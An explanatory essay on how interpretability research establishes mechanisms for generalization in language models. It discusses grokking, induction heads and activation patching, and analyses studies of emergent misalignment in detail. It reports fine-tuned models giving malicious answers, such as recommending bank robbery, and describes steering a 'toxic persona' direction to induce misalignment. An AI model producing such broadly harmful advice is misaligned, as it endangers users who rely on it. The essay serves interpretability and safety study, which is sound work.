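# What evidence establishes a mechanism for a generalization phenomenon in language models

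## What does it mean to say that one mechanism explains a generalization?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Engineers train it on examples and then use it on inputs that match none of them, so its usefulness depends on how it generalizes. The way it generalizes sometimes surprises them. A generalization phenomenon is a regular pattern in a model's behavior on inputs unlike its training inputs. The mechanism of the phenomenon is the set of parts, in the model or in its training, whose interactions produce that pattern.

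The definition is close to one from the philosophy of science. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, take a mechanism to be a collection of entities whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. Research on the insides of neural networks also uses the word in a much stricter sense. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a study of the field's vocabulary, traces the word to "causal mechanisms" and records a recent definition that requires a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs. Researchers have come close to that for very small networks. For large ones they usually have evidence about only a few parts, and it is hard to work out how much that evidence supports.

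### The parts of a model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token's position, called the residual stream. The model has a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back in. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and copies over a transformed version of the information there. The rest of the layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, consists of simple units called neurons and works on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

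A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The original model is the model before fine-tuning. To save memory, engineers often fine-tune with a low-rank adapter. They keep a large weight matrix fixed and train a correction to it, which is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter reduces the number of trainable values from nearly 17 million to about 65,000. Weight decay shrinks every weight toward zero at each training step. In the common AdamW optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, it shrinks each weight by 0.1 percent per step. If the training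 examples do nothing to sustain a weight, it halves in about 700 steps.

### Three phenomena

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure answers to Python coding requests, then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The model gave malicious or illegal answers to some of them. Training on bad advice had an even stronger effect than training on insecure code. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly with a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

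Grokking is when a network starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. The standard case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

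In the third case, a model given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" continues "sat on the mat". It also continues repeated strings of random tokens, which it cannot have memorized. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces this behaviour to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the position after it. The second, called the induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. The paper proposes that induction heads produce most in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using material in its prompt, without any change to its weights. It measures in-context learning by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token of a text with the error at the 50th.

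### Run-time claims and training claims

There are two quite different ways to answer the question of why the modular-addition network gets 100 + 50 right. One describes what happens inside it during the calculation. Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For a frequency *w* = 2π*k*/113, it represents the inputs *a* and *b* by their sines and cosines and combines them with the identity

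cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

It then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which peaks when *c* is the correct sum. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, since the correct answer scores 1 and some wrong candidate always scores above 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, and no wrong candidate scores high on all of them.

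The other answer is that weight decay gradually removed the memorized solution during training and left the general one. This is a training claim, which explains why training produced one behaviour and not another, whereas the rotation account is a run-time claim about which internal parts produce the behaviour when the trained model runs. In philosophy, Craver and colleagues take a similar distinction from Wesley Salmon, between constitutive explanation, which describes a phenomenon's components, and etiological explanation, which describes its earlier causes.

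A claim about how a trained network works can hold while a claim about what training requires fails, as happened with grokking. The evidence for rotation is very good. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the five key frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they deleted the other 95 percent of frequencies, performance improved slightly. They also reported that grokking did not occur without regularization (training penalties such as weight decay). However, *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) describes transformers that learned addition modulo 97 with no weight decay. They overfitted for a long time and then slowly generalized, some only after more than 500,000 steps, whereas every run with weight decay generalized within 6,000. Nanda and colleagues ran their main experiment for 40,000 passes, so they would not have seen generalization that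 took half a million. Weight decay therefore greatly shortens the wait for late generalization but isn't always necessary. This doesn't affect the rotation account of the original networks, which rests on their finished weights and activations.

Comparing fine-tuning datasets can also support a claim about training without examining the model's internals, though it doesn't identify which part of the model is responsible. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct answers to the same sorts of question, and no misalignment followed. So the wrong answers matter, not just the fine-tuning on code or car repair. To test whether apparent intent also matters, Betley and colleagues designed a control in which the user requests insecure code for teaching.

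Papers on emergent misalignment often draw conclusions about training from findings about the model at run time. A researcher compares a misaligned model with the original, finds a direction in activation space that differs between them, and concludes that training worked through that direction, though it could just as well be a by-product. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this point about earlier work and extracts its own candidate, a small set of directions linked to personas, before any misaligned model exists. This is an improvement because fine-tuning cannot have created directions that were already there. Showing that training worked through them still requires evidence that it would have gone differently without them.

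### How strong is the claim?

"X explains B" can mean at least six things, where X is part of a model or its training and B is the behaviour.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| X correlates with B | X is present or active when B occurs |
| X affects B | Changing X changes B |
| X is needed for B | Without X, B fails |
| X is enough for B | Supplying X alone brings B about in a model that otherwise lacks it |
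| X accounts for most of B | X contributes more than half of B on a stated measure |
| X is the only route to B | Nothing else in the model can produce B |

Many of these explanations begin with a correlation. Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning improve sharply during the same short period of training when induction heads formed. That correlation alone doesn't rule out the possibility that some third change caused both.

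The weight-decay claim was based on evidence that weight decay affects generalization, not that generalization needs it. *Omnigrok* (2022) varied the strength of weight decay on the same addition task and found that models with less of it spent longer overfitting before they generalized. This dose-response relationship is solid evidence of an effect, but it does not show what happens without weight decay. At very low strengths, the models generalized sooner than the trend predicted.

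A part of a model can be needed for a behaviour without being enough to produce it, and the reverse is also possible. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a methods guide, gives a toy example using the phrase "Nobel Peace". An attention head passes on the information that "Nobel" came earlier, and a neuron in the next layer combines this with "Peace". Disrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) removes the behaviour, so all of them are needed. But when they are restored one at a time in a disrupted run, only the neuron brings the behaviour back. If instead two heads can each do a job alone, each is enough and neither is needed. Showing that a part is needed may also do little to explain a particular behaviour, since deleting the embeddings, for example, would break nearly everything a model does.

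To claim that a mechanism explains "most" of a generalization, one must specify a measure and the total being explained. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for the claims that induction heads contribute to some of in-context learning and to the majority of it. For small attention-only models, they called the evidence strong and causal for both claims. For large models, they rated the evidence for the majority claim as medium and entirely correlational. Their caution was sensible, because *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) has since argued that function-vector heads, a largely separate group, drive in-context learning.

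The claim that a mechanism is the only route to a generalization is the hardest to support and the easiest to make by accident, because writing "the mechanism" instead of "a mechanism" implies it. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to standards of evidence, recommends writing "a circuit" that reproduces a behaviour under a named search procedure, rather than "the circuit" for it. Different procedures can return different circuits that perform about equally well. The guide also separates a component's identity from its role. An experiment may show that a certain attention head matters to a behaviour, but a label such as "name-mover head" adds a hypothesis about what the head does, which needs its own test.

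### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a three-rung ladder, and *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) applies it to research on model internals. The paper's running example is refusal, as when a model declines to help with a harmful request. Let *h* be the activations at some layer and *y* the outcome, either refusal or compliance.

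*h* and *y* are associated if *h* carries information about *y*, meaning that *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*). An observer can then predict refusal from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that influences both the layer and the refusal.

In an intervention, an experimenter sets the activations *h* to a chosen value *h*′ and lets the rest of the computation run, which gives the output distribution *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)). If the refusal rate changes, the activations affect refusal on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues stress that this result does not establish that the activations are "the" refusal mechanism, and does not guarantee the same result on a new kind of jailbreak.

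A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a particular prompt it complied with if *h* had taken a different value. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

On this view, "needed" is a counterfactual claim, and the usual intervention experiment doesn't establish it because it reports an average over many prompts. That standard seems a little strict for neural networks. Unlike a doctor, who can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, a researcher can rerun a model on the identical prompt with one activation changed and everything upstream the same. The second run gives the counterfactual for that edit on that prompt. Deciding what else to hold fixed is still hard. If other attention heads compensate when one is removed, the answer depends on whether the experimenter lets them. Joshi and colleagues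 list it as an open question when patching (swapping activations between runs) gives a true counterfactual answer.

Their criticism of the literature is valid either way. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could support a stronger reading than the method allowed. That figure depends on how one ranks verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) applies a more definite test, whether a paper has a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would establish its causal claim. None of the ten papers it checked had one. Neither did any of the 30 papers in a second audit with two human coders, though some of that audit's other counts changed with the coding rules.

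The ladder also applies to training, where one possible intervention is to run the same training with and without weight decay. Changing the activations of a finished model intervenes only on that model, so even a clean result does not explain why training produced a model that works that way.

### When does a part belong to the mechanism?

Philosophers of neuroscience have argued for about two decades over the closely related problem of how to tell which activity inside an animal contributes to a behaviour and which merely happens at the same time. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour of the whole. It is sufficient to show that changing the part's activity changes the behaviour, and that changing the behaviour changes the part's activity. For example, a worm backs away when its head is touched, but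 not if a certain touch neuron is silenced, and that neuron fires when a tap on the head makes the worm back away.

The test is easy to apply to language models. Researchers can remove an induction head and see whether the model still continues repeated text, then give the model repeated text and see whether the head responds.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the second half of the test cannot work as Craver intended. Craver relies on James Woodward's theory of causation, in which a proper intervention on one thing to test its effect on another may reach the second only through the first. But the behaviour of a whole cannot change unless some of its parts change, and on the usual view the whole consists of its parts' activity rather than causing it. Whatever changes the whole must therefore also act on the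 parts by a path that does not go through the whole, which Woodward rules out. An intervention that reaches its target by more than one path is "fat-handed", and every intervention on a whole is fat-handed for this reason. In their example, touching a mimosa leaf both folds the leaf and releases potassium in the cells that fold it. If Woodward's rule is relaxed to allow such interventions, the test no longer shows that a part belongs to the mechanism, because the shared cause is enough to explain why part and whole change together.

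They add a condition to solve this problem. If researchers keep finding new ways to change the behaviour, and every one also changes at least one of a particular set of parts, then the best explanation is that those parts make up the behaviour. This inference is inductive, and one counterexample would overturn it.

Craver and colleagues answered by redescribing the experiments. They say that experimenters intervene on the input to a process, not on "the whole". A tap on the worm's head is the input, the reversal is the output, and the question is whether the neuron lies causally between them. They ask for three results: blocking the part disturbs the output, stimulating the part produces the output, and supplying the normal input activates the part on the way to the output. They add a matching condition, that induced activity must be of the same kind and in the same range as natural activity.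 For example, overstimulating the touch neuron can kill it, but that isn't evidence that brushing the worm's head does.

This version suits language models well because a prompt is a clear input and the next-token scores are a clear output. The matching condition also helps in judging experiments. Wang and colleagues induced misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o by adding a "toxic persona" direction to its activations, and suppressed them in fine-tuned models by subtracting it. What the experiment can establish depends partly on the size of the addition, because one much larger than anything fine-tuning produces might yield harmful text through a mechanism that no fine-tuned model uses.

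Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test turns the part-whole relation into ordinary causation, and that it gives no way to show that a part is irrelevant. The first objection is not a problem for research on transformers, where most experiments look for causal influence between input and output. The second is a practical problem. Craver and colleagues themselves give the example of the kidneys. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood alone, so removing one changes nothing, yet both belong to the mechanism. A transformer with spare heads can behave in the same way, so if deleting a head leaves the behaviour intact, that does not show the head is irrelevant.

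## What does it show if patching activations restores the old behaviour?

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives harmful advice, but stops when a researcher replaces the outputs of five attention heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model. The harmful advice must have depended on those outputs in some way. Copying activations from one run into another is called activation patching. What a successful patch shows depends heavily on whether the researcher copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one or the reverse, and on how much of the model the patch covered.

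### How a patch works

Standard activation patching uses one model and two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation (say, the output of one MLP layer) with the saved value, and let the computation continue. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", that layer carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. This comparison doesn't detect information the prompts share, such as that both ask for a location.

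Researchers can study fine-tuning by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and copying activations from one to the other. This works because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the original, so a given head is still recognizably the same part in both. To patch a whole generated answer, researchers feed the text so far to both models, copy the chosen activations across, sample the next token, and repeat.

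A restoring patch puts the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model. If the new behaviour disappears, it depended on the changed activations at that site, at least on the prompts tested. Those activations may not be enough to cause the behaviour, since it may also depend on changes elsewhere. An inducing patch tests this by putting the fine-tuned model's activations into the original model. If the original model then shows the new behaviour, the changed activations are enough to cause it.

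*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes restoring the old behaviour as a test of which activations are "sufficient", meaning enough to bring that behaviour back. The same result also shows which activations are needed for the new behaviour, so the usual vocabulary can be confusing.

The two directions can disagree. Suppose fine-tuning changed two heads, A and B, and a researcher patches only A.

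| What the new behaviour requires | Restoring patch on A | Inducing patch on A |
|---|---|---|
| Both changed heads | Removes the behaviour | Has no effect |
| Either changed head | Has no effect | Produces the behaviour |

A patch that leaves the output unchanged is hard to interpret. If the behaviour requires changes to two heads, patching only one of them won't induce it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but that doesn't follow when two heads are needed.

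### Five heads in three misaligned models

Haseeb and Tahir used both directions to study emergent misalignment (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026). They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with low-rank adapters. They trained one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice, and one on extreme-sports recommendations. On 168 prompts outside the training topics, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time, respectively.

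To find the heads responsible, they first needed a measure of misalignment inside the model. They took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned response, and ran each fine-tuned model on both. They averaged the residual stream over each response and subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one. The mean of these differences is a direction *v* that points from aligned towards misaligned text. They measured it at layer 23 of 36, where fine-tuning had shifted the activations clearly towards *v* in all three models. As a check, they added *v* to the activations at that layer, and misaligned answers became more common. In the sports model, for example, the number rose from 30 to 48 out of 80.

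They then tested each of the 368 heads in earlier layers. They copied the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's layer-23 activations *h* towards *v*:

score = cos(*h* with the patch, *v*) − cos(*h* without it, *v*).

This is an inducing patch, although Haseeb and Tahir call the score "restoration". The same three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five for every model. Independent random choices would almost never overlap that much, but the three rankings weren't fully independent, because all three directions came from the same pairs of responses, which the medical model had written.

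Haseeb and Tahir's main experiment was a restoring patch. As each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with the original model's. They sampled 16 answers to each of nine test prompts and had another language model judge them. They also ran a matched control, which is the same intervention on a comparable target that should not matter if the hypothesis is correct. For this they used ten random sets of heads per model. Each set had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected five and included none of them.

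| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Selected minus random, in percentage points | −10.6 | −42.8 | −31.5 |
| 95% interval for that difference | −20.2 to −1.7 | −53.9 to −31.9 | −44.7 to −19.7 |

For finance and sports, this is good evidence that the selected heads matter. Random replacements did nothing to reduce misalignment, while the selected ones removed about three quarters of it. The medical result is much weaker, because random replacements account for about a third of the fall and the interval for the remainder comes close to zero. The medical model also still gave misaligned answers 22.9 percent of the time, so some of its misalignment doesn't depend on the changed outputs of those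 five heads.

Haseeb and Tahir calculated the intervals by resampling the prompts, which is the right method for repeated answers to the same question, but nine prompts are too few to represent the range of things people ask a model. These nine also produced more misalignment than the set of 168. The control also has a weakness, because it matches heads by layer but not by how much fine-tuning changed them. Replacing a head that fine-tuning barely changed will do almost nothing, whatever the head's role. Random sets of heads with equally large changes would be a harder test of the selected heads.

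The evidence that these heads are enough to cause misalignment is weaker. When Haseeb and Tahir put all five changed outputs into the original model, its activations moved towards *v* by about a fifth of the difference between the two models in the medical case, and about half in the finance and sports cases. They measured only this internal shift, not the answers the patched model would write. The study supports the claim that the heads are needed for much of the misalignment, but it doesn't show that they can produce it in a model that otherwise lacks it.

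Haseeb and Tahir also tested whether the three shared heads function similarly in each model by moving their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another. They used fixed responses and measured how strongly each model preferred the misaligned response to the aligned one, in average log-probability per token. The finance model's preference was 0.013. It fell to −0.107 with the original model's heads and came back up to −0.037 with the medical model's heads. Averaged over prompts, the medical heads recovered 59 percent of the effect of the finance model's own heads. Across all six pairings, average recovery ranged from 59 to 119 percent, and the two lowest figures both had the medical model as the donor. The heads are therefore at least partly interchangeable. However, recovery on individual prompts ranged from 2 to 273 percent, and the test did not cover answers the models wrote themselves.

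### Patching too much, or one part at a time

A patch that covers a whole layer can restore the old behaviour whatever the mechanism was. Write the original model as *g*(*h*(*x*)), where *x* is the prompt, *h* is everything up to the patched layer and *g* is everything after it. Fine-tuning turns this into *g*′(*h*′(*x*)). Replacing the entire residual stream at that layer, at every position, with the original model's gives *g*′(*h*(*x*)). If fine-tuning changed the later layers little, this is nearly the original model's output, and the result would be the same for any *h*′. After the last layer only the conversion to logits remains, so a patch there must succeed unless fine-tuning changed that step. The experiment is useful for showing how early in the model the patch starts to work. A failed patch also shows that the later layers can produce the new behaviour even from the original model's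 activations.

Smaller patches have the same problem to a lesser degree. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that the output of a component copied from a clean run also reflects the clean input it received from every earlier layer. When Haseeb and Tahir took a layer-21 head's output from the original model, they also undid whatever fine-tuning had done to that head's inputs. Some of the fall in misalignment could therefore come from removing the effects of changes in earlier layers, which only pass through these heads.

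Path patching can show whether component A affects the output only through a later component B or also directly. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching applies the patch only to the connection from A to B and leaves all other connections unchanged. In a fine-tuned model, researchers can also undo the changes to a head's weights while letting the head keep reading the fine-tuned model's activations. If misalignment still falls, the changes within the head matter, not just the changes to its input.

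Patching several layers together can also make a behaviour look more localized than it is. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They compared restoring the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at once with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of the joint patch was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. They recommend starting with single layers and interpreting any joint effect as belonging to the whole window.

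However, if patching head B alone changes the logits by 0.5, that doesn't show that B would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head A. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain why in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* When a researcher patches A, B recalculates its output, and when they patch B, A keeps its old value, so single patches never set the two independently. Suppose the effect on the output is a cubic polynomial in the heads' values and each head depends linearly on the earlier ones. With two heads, the polynomial has 10 free coefficients, and single patches can determine only 7 combinations of them. With five heads, it has 56 coefficients, and single patches can determine only 16 combinations.

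The direct check needs two more runs for each pair of patched values. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the logit difference with A's output set to *u* and B's to *v*, and let 0 stand for the unpatched output. The quantity

*T* = *Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed.

Kadu and colleagues measured *T* in GPT-2 small on a task common in this literature. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John hands over a drink, and the model has to supply the recipient's name, "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this ability to a circuit in which "S-Inhibition" heads steer later "Name Mover" heads away from the repeated name, and the Name Movers copy the other name to the output. In a typical run, *T* averaged only 2.6 percent of the Name Mover's usual effect, and a preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found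 small values. So adding up single effects works well for these heads, though the experiment fixed the Name Mover's output and didn't test how the earlier heads influence it. Haseeb and Tahir replaced their five heads together, so their main result doesn't rely on adding single effects. But they ranked heads by testing them one at a time, and could have missed heads that matter only in combination.

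### Activations the model never produces

Patching can put a model into a state that no real input would cause. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*, and two prompts give the points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*). Copying the second point's second coordinate into the first gives (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that coordinate patching eventually produces points outside the natural range for almost any shape of natural activations. It also measures such departures for three popular kinds of intervention.

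Their worked example shows how this can mislead. A small network classifies an input as A if any of three units is active. The third unit computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄ and is active only if the result is positive. The natural class-A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural class-B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is inactive for all four. Suppose a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class-B example. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates the third unit and switches the network's answer to A. The switch comes entirely from that unit, which plays no part in how the network classifies natural class-A activations.

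Some unnatural activations are harmless. If the next layer's weights *W* map a change *d* in the activation *h* to zero, then *W*(*h* + *d*) = *Wh*, and the change can't affect anything later in the network. But a change that looks harmless in one context can alter the output in another. Grant and colleagues extend their example so that the same patch gives the intended class with one background value and a third, unrelated class with another.

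Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the patched activation back onto the range of natural ones and checking whether the effect remains. In their example it disappears. Researchers can also look for units that become active only under the patch, and repeat the experiment in varied contexts. Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, so these checks can make a harmful departure seem more or less likely but can't confirm it or rule it out.

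In Haseeb and Tahir's experiment, each replacement output came from a real run of the original model but was added to a residual stream that fine-tuning had altered. Neither model might ever produce that mixture by itself. The random replacements created the same kind of mixture in the same layers but didn't reduce misalignment in the finance and sports models, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the large falls in misalignment seen there with the original model's outputs.

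### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component, because a model may store a feature as a combination of many neurons. If *a* and *b* are the source and destination activations and *v* has length 1, the patched activation is

*b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*) *v*.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce exactly the expected behaviour through a direction that the model does not normally use. In the paper's toy network, an input *x* produces three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value normally carries the signal, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is zero for every input. Patching from an input *x*′ along the direction that combines the first two values equally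 changes the hidden values to ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*), so the output is (*x*′ − *x*) + *x* = *x*′. The network behaves as if its input were *x*′ because the difference in the first value has made the second nonzero, while the third has not changed.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They used an optimizer to search for a direction that represents which of the two names came first, and looked for it in the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. Patching the best direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights multiply to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5 percent. Patching the entire MLP layer slightly increased the preference for the correct name. A direction in the residual stream passed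 the same tests, with reductions of 140.7 percent for the direction, 127.5 percent after a similar removal and 123.6 percent for the whole residual stream. (Above 100 percent, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues criticize. They argue that real features will often have a part that later weights ignore, so removing that part is a bad test. They apply the test to the third hidden value in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine. With *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, an ordinary patch on that value gives 5. With the ignored part removed, the patch gives only 1.8, so the test would reject a genuine direction.

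That number depends on whether one rescales the vector after the removal. Wu and colleagues patch along the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch on the whole line that the remaining vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes this version of the test. The toy network has only one output, so only one line in its hidden space affects that output, and both directions reduce to that line once the ignored part is removed. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test works. The GPT-2 results are more useful because there the test did separate the MLP direction from the residual-stream direction.

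Wu and colleagues also criticize the size of the GPT-2 effect. The MLP patch changed the model's top answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, and that patching three with effects this large would change it reliably. Their argument is stronger here, since few single components could change the top answer on their own. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall result is more convincing, because the search fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may simply make the model return one particular answer.

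Part of the dispute is about the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, one of which the patch exposes. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is evidence against the idea that training had put a meaningful signal in the layer. Under either description, a run-time claim needs more support than a successful patch along one direction, because the patch doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. The useful checks are to patch the whole component, remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore, and repeat the search with random weights. Patching the residual stream also reduces the risk, because all communication between layers at a position passes through it.

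### Results that depend on the source run or the metric

Patching traces the difference between two runs, so changing one of the runs can change which parts of the model seem to matter. Some researchers create the second run by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words, and others swap in a different name or landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared these methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly in the middle MLP layers, at two to five times the height of the peak with swapped words.

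Zhang and Nanda's results on the Mary-and-John task suggest that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. On normal prompts, the Name Mover heads gave 58 percent of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the names kept this pattern with the roles reversed, but adding noise split the attention between the two names. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads brought back the model's full preference for the correct name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The results also depended on which word was altered. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", patching found at most one of the three Name Mover heads. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary", almost every version of the method found all three.

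The metric can hide or exaggerate a component's importance. Some heads work against the correct answer, so restoring one should make that answer less likely. But if the altered prompt has already reduced the answer's probability to 3 percent, it can't fall by more than 3 points, and the head looks unimportant. The logit difference has no such floor, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda recommend it. However, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a patch that simply damages the model will weaken its confidence in the wrong answer, and the resulting rise in logit difference looks like progress towards the right one. Metrics with a threshold can also attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to move the model past the threshold. Researchers can address these problems by using several metrics and several source runs, and by checking the logits of both answers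 separately.

Haseeb and Tahir counted an answer as misaligned only if the judge scored it below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence, so a patch could appear to succeed by turning harmful answers into nonsense. But patching raised the number of coherent answers from 109 to 115 out of 144 in the medical model, from 118 to 132 in the finance model, and from 113 to 132 in the sports model.

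### Why training put the behaviour there

A patch that passes all of these checks is still only evidence about how the model produces the behaviour at run time. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their patches don't isolate the weight changes responsible for misalignment, and identifying those changes still wouldn't explain why training made them. Their three models share an original model, adapter settings and an optimizer seed, so the same heads could recur because something in Qwen2.5-3B makes them easy for training to use, or because the training runs were so similar.

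The patches also don't show whether the bad examples could produce broad misalignment only by changing these heads. Perhaps many other changes would have produced it too, and this one happened to reduce the training error fastest. In that case, a model would still become misaligned if these heads couldn't change. Patching the finished model would give the same result either way, so a researcher would have to repeat the fine-tuning with these heads held fixed to find out.

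## What does it show if a change to the input removes the behaviour?

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the text a model receives, without directly editing its weights or activations. Studies of emergent misalignment do this in two ways. One is an input perturbation, which changes one feature of the prompt at test time, such as its format, but keeps the request the same. The other is to rewrite the training data, fine-tune a second model on it, and ask both models the same questions.

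Let *r*(*D*, *x*) be the rate of misaligned answers to prompt *x* from a model fine-tuned on dataset *D*. An input perturbation compares *r*(*D*, *x*) with *r*(*D*, *x*′), where *x*′ is a changed prompt and the weights stay the same. If the rates differ by more than chance, the finished model's behaviour depends on something that differs between the prompts. Rewriting the data compares *r*(*D*, *x*) with *r*(*D*′, *x*), where *D*′ is the rewritten dataset. A difference there supports the training claim that what the model learned depended on something that differs between the datasets, as long as the researchers train several models on each dataset to rule out luck.

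Neither comparison shows which part of the model uses the feature. Changing a word alters the embeddings, and the change can spread to every later layer. If misalignment falls when a prompt no longer looks like code, the part responsible could be one attention head that responds to code, or hundreds of neurons that each have a small effect.

### The same content as advice or as code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the format of the training data matters when its content stays the same. They converted two conversational datasets, bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences, into programming tasks. In one example, the user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant says it is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. In the converted version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of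 music, and the function returns the same sentence. They also converted insecure code into coding advice. They fine-tuned models on each version and tested them on Betley and colleagues' questions. Converting the data reduced misalignment for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5 percent on average.

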